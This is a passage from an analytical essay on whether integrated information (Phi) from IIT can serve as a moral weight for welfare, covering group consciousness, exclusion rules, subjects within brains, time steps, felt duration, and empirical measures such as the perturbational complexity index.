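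Engel and Malone recorded only who was talking or typing at each moment. They estimated phi as how much more information the group's past activity gave about its later activity when they analysed the group as a whole than when they analysed its parts separately. This estimate correlated with collective intelligence at 0.40 in groups that met face to face and 0.35 in groups that used chat. Both correlations were statistically significant, though the first only just (p = 0.047).

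Their second study covered the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles. Groups that produced better articles tended to have higher phi, but the correlations were weak, between 0.07 and 0.13. After they controlled for the number of editors and edits, phi still differed significantly across quality classes overall, but the highest class no longer clearly differed from the lowest. In the third study, they sampled traffic on one internet backbone over six years. With a correction for a change in the recording hardware, the estimated phi of groups of 100 machines rose over that period.

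Phi may therefore be a useful measure of how well a group works together, though Engel and Malone accept that simpler measures might predict performance equally well. Their findings are very weak evidence that any group is conscious. Engel and Malone used approximations to an earlier version of phi and estimated them from observed behaviour, whereas IIT requires knowing what a system would do from every possible state. They also didn't compare a group's value with that of a member's brain, the comparison that exclusion depends on.

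Engel and Malone find it undesirable that, under exclusion, people in a richly connected online democracy would all become unconscious once its phi rose slightly above theirs. They suggest developing a version of IIT that greatly weakens or drops exclusion, so that conscious people could belong to a conscious group. They don't claim to have shown that groups are conscious.

### Counting without exclusion

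Tononi's own earlier work contains a weaker rule. As Schwitzgebel reads the papers from 2004 to 2009, a set of units failed to be conscious only if it was part of a larger set with a higher value. A highly integrated part and a less integrated whole could both be conscious. Here is how the rules apply to the ten-unit example, still using proportional weights, a welfare of −5 for each subject and only the three candidates already listed:

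| Rule | Subjects before the change | Weighted total | Subjects after the change | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | A, B | −175 | Whole | −5,000,000 |
| Earlier rule | A, B, whole | −5,000,175 | Whole | −5,000,000 |
| No exclusion | A, B, whole | −5,000,175 | A, B, whole | −5,000,175 |

The earlier rule almost eliminates the jump in the weighted total, because the whole counts as a subject both before and after the change. This is an advantage for anyone who weights by Φ. But the rule also lets subjects overlap, so the same units can contribute to the total twice, and two people in conversation may together be a third subject.

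Without an exclusion rule, every set with a φs above zero would be a subject, and the three candidates in the table would be only a small part of the list. If all ten units interact strongly enough, all 1,013 sets of two or more units could be subjects. Each unit would belong to 511 of them, so the sum might count what seemed to be one pain hundreds of times. A system of 20 units could contain more than a million subjects, and one of 300 units about 2 × 10^90.

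The number of subjects also depends heavily on wiring. The six-unit ring would still be only one subject, because no smaller group within it forms a loop. But in a densely connected system, each extra unit roughly doubles the number of subjects. Even someone who rejected Φ as a moral weight and counted all subjects equally would then give larger systems of this kind exponentially more influence.

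*Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* proposes modifying exclusion rather than abolishing it, as one way to reconcile IIT with the view that consciousness is the inner nature of matter. Kammerer has proposed a different principle, which would rule out conscious groups made up of conscious beings. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that this principle seems ad hoc and makes a group's consciousness depend on internal details of its members.

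One could also keep the overlapping subjects but count those that share most of their units as one when adding up welfare. That would require a cut-off for how much overlap makes two subjects count as one, and a small change in overlap near the cut-off could again change the number of subjects.

### Many subjects in one brain

In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules consider whether a person's brain contains subjects other than the one who speaks. The argument that it does has two premises. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and anything that would be conscious alone remains conscious as part of a larger conscious system. A supporter of IIT can accept the first premise, but the exclusion postulate contradicts the second.

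If the argument works, it could greatly affect comparisons between species. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has 220 million, so at one subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain would contain about 400 times as many subjects as a chicken's. Even someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.2 should expect about 17 times as many (0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1). The expected number is larger if subsystems of 10,000 neurons, about as many as some insects have, might be conscious. Someone who gives that claim and each premise a probability of 0.05 should expect a human brain to contain about 1,076 subjects.

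Fischer and his co-authors think the probabilities should be very low. They argue that the evidence for many theories of consciousness comes from brain activity that accompanies people's reports of their experiences, and this doesn't show that the same kind of activity is conscious in a subsystem that can't report anything. They also point out that evolution shaped parts of the human brain to contribute to a person's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect a fly-sized part to do everything that makes a fly conscious, if flies are conscious. Even if hidden subjects exist, they may feel neither good nor bad, or their feelings may not match what the person reports.

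They also doubt that the hypothesis would do much to favour spending on humans, because animal brains would contain subsystems too. According to estimates they cite without endorsing, campaigns to improve the lives of chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if chicken and human welfare count equally. On those estimates, the chicken campaigns would still do more good per dollar if the benefits to humans were multiplied by 400.

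The objection about reports has less force against IIT, which claims to explain what consciousness is and so applies to systems that can't report anything. If IIT is right, much more depends on whether exclusion is true. Even with 99 per cent confidence in exclusion, hidden subjects might still dominate the sum. If there is a 1 per cent chance that every set of units in a dense 300-unit network is a subject, the expected number of subjects is about 2 × 10^88. Someone who maximised expected welfare would then act almost entirely on a possibility they considered very unlikely.

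In a comment on the post by Fischer and his co-authors, Roelofs calls the assumption that conscious subsystems don't overlap unmotivated. He thinks that without this assumption, the number of subjects in a brain may be indeterminate. He considers the hemispheres especially promising candidates for conscious subsystems, because people can live with only one.

### Copies and fractions of an experience

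Two subjects that share no parts can still have exactly the same experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. This matters ethically because if copying a brain in severe pain added no pain, there would seem to be no moral objection to making the copy.

Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* argues that some systems that run a computation on unreliable components, or partly in parallel, have a fractional number of identical experiences. As a rough illustration, two circuits in a computer might carry out every step of the same pain-producing calculation side by side. If someone dismantles the second circuit piece by piece, there may be no obvious moment at which two pains become one. Partway through, there might be one and a half pains. That would presumably be worse than one pain and better than two, even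 though the pain would feel the same in every case.

IIT also implies that two physically separate copies are two subjects. Neither affects the other, so a partition between them changes nothing, and the φs of the pair is zero. Each copy is a complex with its own Φ. If two separate six-unit rings each have one unit on, each ring has a Φ of 7.65. If each ring could suffer and had a welfare of −1, the total under proportional weights would be −15.3, twice that for one ring. Signals from one ring to the other wouldn't merge them unless signals also came back.

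But IIT has no fractional subjects. A set of units either is a complex or isn't, so the number of subjects changes only in whole steps while someone dismantles the second circuit. Φ can change between those steps, but it measures how conscious each subject is, whereas Bostrom's fractions measure how many identical experiences there are.

Under proportional weights, copying a mind can also add far less to the weighted total than enlarging it. Copying a five-unit mind doubles the total if both copies have the same welfare. Joining the two into one ten-unit complex reverses the split described earlier and could multiply their combined weight by about 2^991. If an engineer links the copies and gradually strengthens the connections, the φs of the pair may eventually exceed that of either copy. At that point, two subjects in identical pain become one subject, possibly with far more weight than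 both had together.

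## Time step, speed and duration

An hour of toothache is worse than a minute of it, so a welfare total has to cover time as well as subjects. Φ alone doesn't cover time, because it is calculated for a system in one state and measured in ibits, not ibits per second. To get from Φ to the badness of an hour's toothache, one also needs to know how long each state lasts and how to add successive states together.

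### Choosing the units and the time step

The transition probability matrix records how likely each state is to come next, but "next" could mean a millisecond or a minute later, and the units could be molecules, neurons or groups of neurons. Albantakis and colleagues settle both choices the same way they settle the borders of a subject. The combination of units and time step with the highest φs is the one that exists.

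*Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) argued that causal power can be stronger at a coarser level of description than at the finest, even though the finest leaves nothing out. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) reached a similar result by evaluating simple systems at different scales of space and time. Both papers predate version 4.0 of the theory.

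Noise is one reason a coarser description can score higher. Suppose each of 18 neurons enters its expected state with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 by chance. All 18 do so with probability 0.8¹⁸, or about 0.018. The intrinsic effect information is then 0.018 × 18 × log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.22 ibits.

We can also treat the neurons as six groups of three. The neurons in each group should all be in the same state, and the majority decides whether the group is on. If the neurons err independently, each group is right with probability 0.896. The intrinsic effect information is then 0.896⁶ × 6 × log₂(0.896/0.5), or 2.61 ibits, nearly twelve times as much as for the individual neurons. Averaging over several time steps can reduce noise in the same way. Whether φs also rises depends on the wiring.

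*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rules for macro units. A macro unit combines several smaller units, several time steps, or both. It must have exactly two states, so a rule must translate every possible sequence of its parts' states into "on" or "off". Two parts over two steps have 16 possible sequences, which allows 65,534 different rules. The correct rule is the one that gives the whole system the highest φs.

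The parts of a unit must also be integrated with one another. In one example, four small units have strong horizontal connections and very weak vertical ones. A single unit has a φs of 0.024 and a vertical pair only 0.005, so the pair doesn't qualify as one unit. It does qualify when the vertical connections are much stronger. The same test applies to a unit defined over a longer time step. The units of the six-unit copying ring all fail it because none of them affects its own next state, so each has a φs of zero on its own.

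The result can also depend on the version of the formula. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) reanalyzes two unreliable AND gates (units that tend to come on only when both inputs are on). In the earlier analysis, treating the pair as one macro unit gave more causal power than treating it as two small ones. With a revised φs that accounts for "intrinsic differentiation", either description can give the higher value, depending on how deterministic the gates are.

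### A step of about 30 milliseconds

In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) assume that human experience has a time step of about 30 milliseconds. Their evidence comes from experiments in which people perceive two stimuli as simultaneous if they are close enough in time, and see a flickering light as steady if it flickers fast enough. The thresholds lie between 10 and 60 milliseconds, depending on the test.

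Comolatti and colleagues predict that φs in the brain's main complex should peak at a time step of about 30 milliseconds, probably because of how quickly synapses and cells act on one another. Confirming this would be a striking success for the theory, but nobody can check it yet. The figure currently comes from the perception experiments, not from IIT.

A conscious present seems to last much longer than 30 milliseconds. Estimates of its length range from about 300 milliseconds to William James's 12 seconds. Someone listening to a melody hears the latest note together with a few that came just before it, and it is unclear how a state lasting 30 milliseconds could contain several notes.

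Comolatti and colleagues model this with a row of seven units, each connected strongly to its neighbour on one side and weakly to its neighbour on the other. A delay line outside the complex feeds the row, so that the units run in order from the one reflecting the latest sound to the one reflecting the oldest. If each unit covers 30 milliseconds, one state of the row holds a trace of about 210 milliseconds.

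The row's wiring also gives its distinctions a direction, with their causes leaning towards the latest sound and their effects towards the oldest. The distinctions overlap in order, each reaching a little further back than the one after it. Comolatti and colleagues argue that the feeling of time flowing is this ordered structure. In their simulation, 79 of the 127 possible groups of units formed distinctions.

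If they are right, the feeling that time passes takes no time to unfold, because all of it is present in a single state. The account is still a conjecture about the brain. They suggest looking for such rows in parts of the cortex that deal with sound, speech and music, but little is known about whether the rows exist.

### One second of pain at two speeds

Imagine two minds with identical causal structures, one of which runs 1,000 times faster than the other. The slow mind has a time step of 25 milliseconds and the fast one a step of 25 microseconds. Each is in mild pain for one second of clock time. Let Φ be 100 and welfare −1 throughout, with f(Φ) = Φ. There are at least three ways to bring time into the total:

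- **Clock time.** Integrate weighted welfare over seconds: W = ∫ f(Φ(t))·u(t) dt.
- **Moments.** Add up the weighted welfare of each successive state: W = Σ f(Φₖ)·uₖ, where k numbers the states.
- **Felt duration.** Multiply the weighted welfare by how long the pain feels: W = f(Φ)·u·D, where D is the number of felt seconds.

For the third rule, suppose that a second feels 1,000 times longer to the fast mind.

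| Rule | Slow mind | Fast mind | Fast ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | −100 × 1 = −100 | −100 × 1 = −100 | 1 |
| Moments | −100 × 40 = −4,000 | −100 × 40,000 = −4,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Felt duration | −100 × 1 = −100 | −100 × 1,000 = −100,000 | 1,000 |

The rows use different units, so only the ratios in the last column are comparable. If someone can relieve only one of these minds, should they toss a coin or help the fast one?

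Φ doesn't determine whether welfare should be summed over seconds or over states. It is calculated from a table of probabilities that contains no time units, and speeding a system up changes when the next state arrives without changing how likely it is. Multiplying Φ by duration in seconds gives a total in ibit-seconds, while adding Φ across states gives a total in ibits. Both are valid quantities. The principle that more consciousness should count for more doesn't settle the choice, because a faster mind has more consciousness per second but the same amount at each moment.

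The clock-time rule gives an awkward result if the fast mind lives through the same 80 years of experience as the slow one but finishes in 29 days. Under the rule, everything good and bad in its life adds up to a thousandth as much, although it has had all the same experiences.

Which rule seems natural may depend on how experience relates to time. On extensional views, an experience of half a second takes half a second to happen, and its earlier and later parts belong to one whole. That suits an integral over clock time. On snapshot views, there is only a series of brief experiences, which suits a sum. Comolatti and colleagues partly agree with the snapshot views. They think a new experience arises at every tick of the clock, though each one contains a feeling of succession. This gives supporters of IIT some reason to count moments.

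### How many moments there are

Moments are hard to count because they can overlap. In one illustration in *Intrinsic units*, a macro unit's state depends on the last eight small time steps. This window slides forward one small step at a time, so the state can change at every small step, not only at every eighth. Eighty small steps contain ten complete windows if the windows are laid end to end, but 73 if overlapping windows are included.

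Comolatti and colleagues suppose that clock time might tick about once a picosecond, or a trillion times a second. In principle, every tick brings a new cause-effect structure, though it will usually be identical or almost identical to the last. A second of human life would then contain either about 33 experiences or about a trillion, depending on whether each tick counts as a new experience.

If every tick counts, and the same ticks underlie both minds, each mind has a trillion experiences per second. The fast mind's pain is then no worse than the slow mind's, as under the clock-time rule. The factor of 1,000 appears only if one counts successive windows, each starting when the last one ends.

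Laying the windows end to end seems more sensible than counting a new moment only when the experience changes, as a defender might propose. Under that proposal, a steady toothache would count once, whether it lasted a second or a week. IIT's rule against counting the same causal power twice within one complex applies to the parts of a system at one time, so using it to justify keeping successive windows separate would require a further assumption.

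The time step can also change within a single brain, and Φ can change with it. In this invented example, a brain has two candidate steps.

| Time step | φs | Φ | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 2.1 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 20 milliseconds | 2.0 | 90,000 | 50 |

The shorter step has the higher φs, so it is the real one. A drug then adds a little noise, which lowers the φs of the shorter step to 1.9 and, for simplicity, leaves the other figures alone. The longer step takes over. Suppose the patient is in pain throughout, with a welfare of −1. Here are the totals for one second, with windows laid end to end:

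| Rule | Before the drug | After the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time, unweighted | −1 | −1 |
| Moments, unweighted | −100 | −50 |
| Clock time, f(Φ) = Φ | −3,000 | −90,000 |
| Moments, f(Φ) = Φ | −300,000 | −4,500,000 |

Depending on the weighting function and the rule for time, the drug may have left the pain unchanged, halved it, or made it 15 or 30 times worse. Finding out which would require settling both, then measuring φs accurately enough to tell 2.1 from 2.0.

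### Whether felt duration matters

Many people would measure pain by how long it feels, rather than in seconds or ticks. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend this view in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They imagine a computer copy of a human brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original, so one second of clock time feels like about 17 minutes to the copy. If the copy were sentenced to two calendar years in prison, the sentence would feel like two thousand years.

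Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a principle of the subjective rate of time, which says that where the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. The principle is appealing because a prisoner, for example, has to live through a sentence as it feels from the inside.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen accepts that it is intuitive to think subjective duration affects how good or bad an experience is, but he argues against this view in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023). He thinks no known account of what subjective duration consists in would make the view plausible, and that on some otherwise plausible accounts, subjective duration looks irrelevant in itself.

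Trying out a few accounts shows the difficulty.

If felt duration is a person's impression of how much time has passed, a patient could shorten the felt duration of her toothache by misjudging how long it lasted. An hour of toothache that seems like ten minutes may be less bad, but that may be because she was distracted and the tooth hurt less. If it hurt just as much at every moment, it is hard to see how misjudging the time could have made the toothache less bad.

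Suppose two people have equally painful toothaches for an hour. If felt duration is the amount of mental activity in a given period, the one whose thoughts are racing suffers for longer than the one whose mind is nearly blank. If felt duration is the number of moments, the third rule is the same as the second.

The philosopher Geoffrey Lee has asked what it would take for one creature's experience to feel longer than another's. This is hard to answer partly because a creature senses time through processes in its own brain. If those processes all speed up together, comparing them with one another reveals no difference. The coffee mug would seem to fall slowly to a fast mind, but in a dark and silent room that mind would have nothing to compare itself with.

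In IIT, Comolatti and colleagues define the duration of any stretch of the felt present as the number of instants in it, which correspond to the smallest distinctions. The fast and slow minds have identical structures, so their felt presents contain the same number of instants, and no single experience feels longer to the fast mind than to the slow one. The fast mind has more experiences per second, but the moments rule already counts those.

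Adding up the felt lengths of all the presents gives a total longer than clock time, because successive presents overlap. With seven units and a step of 25 milliseconds, each present covers 175 milliseconds, and each instant appears in seven presents. The slow mind has 40 presents in a second, so the total is seven felt seconds of pain for every second on the clock.

Comolatti and colleagues also predict that a longer row of units would give a proportionally longer present. More units would normally also mean a higher Φ, so multiplying welfare by both Φ and the length of the present would count the same units twice.

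Their account also distinguishes felt duration from the number of moments. They think strong emotion, meditation or drugs may make time seem slower by changing the strength of connections within the rows. If so, a frightening minute could feel longer than a calm one without containing more experiences. Some people report experiences with no temporal content during deep meditation or on psychedelic drugs. If welfare were multiplied by felt duration and such an experience had none, it would add nothing to the total, even if it were agony.

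### Flicker fusion in other animals

If felt duration or the number of moments matters, a second of another animal's experience may count for more or less than a second of ours. Jason Schukraft looked into this for Rethink Priorities in *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* (2020). The critical flicker-fusion frequency is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Researchers can measure it in animals by training them to respond to flicker or by recording the eye's electrical response.

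The flicker-fusion threshold is roughly 60 flashes a second in humans, 100 in pigeons, 200 in honeybees and 15 in leatherback turtles. If the number of moments experienced per second were proportional to these figures, a honeybee would experience over three times as many moments in one second of pain as a person, and a turtle a quarter as many. Schukraft put the probability that species differ in their experience of time in a morally relevant way at about 70 per cent, and the probability that flicker-fusion frequencies roughly track such differences, even under ideal conditions, at about 40 per cent.

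A recording from the eye shows only how fast the eye responds, and the rest of the brain may be slower. Comolatti and colleagues give an example from human hearing. Some neurons in the brainstem detect differences of microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other. Nobody experiences those microseconds, which only help us hear where the sound came from.

Flicker thresholds also rise with the brightness of the light, but it would be strange if brighter light made pain last longer. Even among humans, the tests that Comolatti and colleagues rely on give thresholds that differ by a factor of six, which is more than the difference between humans and honeybees.

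For a supporter of IIT, the relevant time step is the one at which the animal's φs is highest. Flicker fusion is at best indirect evidence of that time step, because an animal with very fast eyes might have a complex that updates no faster than ours.

### A clock that runs faster than the events

Processors make the problem worse because they run at several speeds at once. Suppose a processor's clock ticks a billion times a second while its program simulates a network of neurons in real time, updating each one every millisecond. The machine could be counted as having a billion moments a second or only a thousand, a millionfold difference.

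According to IIT, this depends only on the φs of the physical circuits, not on the clock rate or the program's rate. The program's rate would count only if groups of circuits acted as proper units over a million clock ticks. The rules in *Intrinsic units* make this difficult on an ordinary processor. The same circuits work on one simulated neuron after another, but no circuit may belong to two macro units, or belong to one while carrying the influence of another. The simulated neurons therefore can't all be units of the machine. A chip with separate circuits for each neuron would avoid this particular obstacle.

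In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour without replicating their experience. But small groups of circuits within the computer might form complexes that update at roughly its clock speed. If each clock cycle counts as a moment of experience, these complexes could have a surprisingly large effect on a welfare total.

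Suppose a tiny complex of circuits has a Φ of 2 and a billion moments a second, while a mind has a Φ of 1,000,000 and 40 moments a second. Suppose also that both have a welfare of −1 and that both can suffer, which is a generous assumption about the circuits.

| Weighting function | Clock time: mind ÷ circuit | Moments: circuit ÷ mind |
|---|---|---|
| f(Φ) = Φ | 500,000 | 50 |
| f(Φ) = √Φ | about 707 | about 35,000 |
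| f(Φ) = 1 + log₁₀ Φ | about 5.4 | about 4.6 million |

Under the clock-time rule, the mind matters more whichever weighting function is used. Under the moments rule, the circuit matters more, and a gentler function greatly increases its lead, because square roots and logarithms shrink the advantage of a high Φ without changing the number of moments. Using a logarithm to stop large minds from dominating the total could therefore let fast minds dominate it.

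An engineer could also double the circuit's share by doubling the clock rate, even if the program still updated its neurons every millisecond and was idle during the extra ticks. Counting only the ticks on which something changes would prevent this, but it would also exclude most of the duration of a steady pain, such as a constant toothache.

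## What measurements of integrated information show so far

Weighting welfare by Φ requires values of Φ, whichever rule for time one chooses. Suppose someone claims that a pig's pain should count a tenth as much as an equally bad human pain because the pig's Φ is a tenth as high. To support this, they would have to measure Φ in both species on the same scale, then show that consciousness and moral importance both rise in proportion to it. Researchers have measured quantities related to Φ in people, monkeys, rodents and flies, but mainly to compare waking brains with unconscious ones of the same species.

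### Why nobody has measured the Φ of a brain

*Integrated Information and State Differentiation* (Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi, 2016) describes two practical obstacles to measuring Phi in a brain. Researchers would have to put the brain into every possible state to fill in its table of transition probabilities, and then test every way of cutting it in two. The six-unit ring has 64 states and 31 such cuts. A system of 300 units has about 2 × 10^90 states, and one of 40 units has about 550 billion cuts.

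Barrett and Mediano (2019) raise a further problem, which a faster computer wouldn't solve. In *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, they argue that Φ has no definite value in a system with memory, where the next state depends on the past as well as the present. For example, a neuron that has just fired needs a moment to recover. If the time step is shorter than that, a silent neuron may be either rested or still recovering. Suppose a rested neuron has a 20 per cent chance of firing at the next step and a recovering one has no chance. The table of transition probabilities used to calculate Φ has room for only one probability after "silent", and the right figure depends on how many silent neurons are rested, which can't be determined from the present state.

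Listing "recovering" as a separate state may not be enough, because IIT has to compare every grain. Barrett and colleagues, who make the same objection to version 4.0, argue that a single grain with memory leaves Φ undefined. They suggest recalculating everything from the system's present state alone, but don't know whether any revision will work. A successful revision could preserve IIT's general picture and still change the ratio between a pig's Φ and a human's.

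### A magnetic pulse and a compression algorithm

The most successful measure inspired by IIT is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced it to help doctors detect consciousness in patients who can't respond.

To measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI), researchers use a coil held against the head to send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, then record the brain's electrical response for 300 milliseconds through electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). They average the responses to many pulses and estimate where and when the cortex responded by more than chance. They record this in a grid of 1s and 0s, with a row for each patch of cortex and a column for each moment. An algorithm then compresses the grid, which becomes shorter the more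 repetition it contains. PCI is the compressed length divided by the approximate compressed length of a random grid with the same proportion of 1s.

PCI is low if the pulse affects only a small area, because most of the grid is empty. It is also low if a large area responds in unison, because the rows repeat one another. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex, but PCI was still only 0.23.

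Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions from 52 people:

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-dreaming sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol, partial sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Propofol, anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon, anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
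| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show only reflexes, while minimally conscious patients sometimes act with apparent purpose. People with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but almost completely paralysed. The two in this study could communicate only by moving their eyes, yet their PCI was as high as healthy people's.

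In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues tested 150 people who could later report whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 on the index separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error, partly because the researchers chose it to fit these same people. But the cut-off also identified 36 of 38 new patients who were minimally conscious.

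Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state had a PCI above the cut-off. They may have been conscious without being able to show it, or their results may have been false positives.

A team in Moscow repeated the test on 24 patients, with analysts who didn't know the diagnoses. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) report in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* that PCI exceeded 0.31 in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 in a vegetative state. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two hadn't improved, and the researchers had no information on the fourth.

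### Turning the index into a weight

These results are good evidence that PCI can help detect consciousness in humans. Using the index as a moral weight would go further than detection, but the idea is appealing because the index falls gradually as people become sedated. The average was 0.55 in healthy people who were awake, 0.39 under partial sedation and 0.23 when they were unconscious.

If weight were proportional to PCI, an unconscious person would have 42 per cent of a waking person's weight, and a partially sedated person would have 71 per cent. If we first subtracted the cut-off of 0.31 and treated negative results as zero, the unconscious person's weight would fall to zero and the partially sedated person's to 33 per cent. Both calculations use the same recordings, which don't show which ratio is right.

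Either rule would also give healthy people unequal weights. The highest waking PCI was 1.5 times the lowest, or 2.8 times after subtracting the cut-off. Casali and colleagues found that the pulse's target and strength did not significantly affect these values.

A higher PCI doesn't necessarily mean more sophisticated behaviour either. Sinitsyn and colleagues found no significant difference in PCI between minimally conscious patients with simpler behaviour and those with more complex behaviour, though the study included only 12 minimally conscious patients.

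### A proxy for Φ

PCI does not approximate Φ. Barrett and colleagues point out that an approximation needs a well-defined target and some limit on the possible error. They compare using PCI as a stand-in for Φ to using a country's GDP as a rough guide to its standard of living. PCI reflects at most two of the properties that IIT requires, integration and information. It is calculated from the brain's response during the 300 milliseconds after a pulse, whereas Φ depends on what a system in one state could do under every possible intervention.

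PCI has a maximum of about 1, while the maximum possible Φ grows extremely fast with the number of units. A brain with twice the PCI of another could therefore have a trillion times as much Φ, or it could have less.

Marshall and colleagues found some support for a different proxy, the number and variety of states a system can enter. This proxy rose with an earlier version of Φ in small simulated networks, where they could calculate both. It is unclear how well this relationship holds in networks the size of a brain.

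Candidate formulas can also give different results for real brains. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (2024) reports that values from an earlier formula for integrated information didn't fall consistently when people lost consciousness, while values from a revised formula did. This is a reason to prefer the revised formula as a marker of consciousness. But many formulas could give lower values under anaesthesia and still give very different ratios of human to mouse Phi.

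### Rodents, monkeys and flies

In 2021, researchers adapted the perturbational complexity index (PCI) for rats by stimulating the brain electrically from inside the skull. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* describes this as the first direct use of the method in living animals other than humans. PCI fell sharply when the awake rats were put under general anaesthesia.

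Another group used a simpler version that counts changes of state in the brain's response. It works with fewer electrodes, and *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) gives its sensitivity in patients as 91.9 per cent, slightly below the original's. In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (2023), the measure averaged 45.5 in 31 mice when they were awake and 16.5 when they were under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Every mouse had a higher value when awake.

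Unlike the original PCI, this version has no upper limit of 1. Dividing the waking mouse average by the human average of 0.55 would give a mouse 83 times the moral weight of a person, but that ratio only reflects the difference in scales.

*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026) comes closest to providing a common scale. It applied one formula to brain scans of 15 humans, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. The researchers calculated integrated information for every pair of brain regions from how the two regions' activity changed over time. The average across pairs fell under anaesthesia in all four species, except in mice given both medetomidine and isoflurane.

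Even here, dividing the human average by the mouse average wouldn't give the ratio of their Φ values, because averaging over pairs removes most of the effect of having more regions, and a human region contains far more neurons than a mouse region.

Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) came closer to IIT's own method in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*. They estimated the structure of integrated information from small sets of recordings in fruit fly brains and found that it collapsed under anaesthesia, which suggests that the structure tracks a fly's arousal. But four recording sites treated as units can form at most 15 distinctions in either a fly or a person, so such an estimate can't show how much larger a human's structure is.

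All the animal studies also lack subjects' own reports of their experience, which Casarotto and colleagues used to check PCI in humans. A rat that stops responding under anaesthesia has probably lost consciousness, but it can't say afterwards whether it was dreaming.

### A contest between two theories

The largest test of IIT didn't measure integrated information. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared IIT with the theory that people become conscious of information when a network involving the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure. Neutral teams, known as the Cogitate Consortium, then collected and analysed the data.

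The study had 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, and recorded from electrodes already implanted in the brains of 34 epilepsy patients.

IIT's supporters made three main predictions:

- **Location.** The back of the cortex should carry the contents of experience, and adding signals from the prefrontal cortex shouldn't help researchers identify what a person is seeing. The results agreed, though the consortium hadn't treated this prediction as critical for IIT.
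- **Duration.** Activity at the back of the cortex should last as long as the experience. IIT passed, but only 25 of 657 electrodes there tracked how long the image stayed on the screen. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, even when the face was still visible.
- **Connection.** Areas at the back of the cortex should stay synchronised throughout the experience. They synchronised only briefly, and at lower frequencies than predicted, so this prediction failed.

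The results also counted against the rival theory. Its supporters expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern in the planned analysis.

IIT's failed prediction about connections counts against its account of the brain, although the epilepsy patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas involved. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. IIT's supporters could change their view of which brain areas matter and keep the formula for Φ. The formula would be just as untested if all three predictions had succeeded. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the study's more important lesson is about the limits of the measurements.

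Another planned experiment, by a group called INTREPID, is more relevant to Φ. It would test whether experience changes when researchers disable neurons that are already silent. IIT predicts that it should, because a silent neuron that could have fired still contributes to the structure. The test won't be perfect, since neurons in a living brain are never completely silent. A positive result would support a distinctive part of the theory, but it wouldn't provide a scale for comparing species.

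Researchers are also preparing to test both theories in mice and monkeys (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

### Whether IIT is scientific

In 2025, critics calling themselves "IIT-Concerned" published a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?" Tononi and his colleagues replied with "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?", and Gomez-Marin and Seth wrote a third article on moving beyond the labels "unscientific" and "pseudo-consciousness". The critics objected, among other things, that IIT implies panpsychism, which raised worries about granting moral status and rights too widely.

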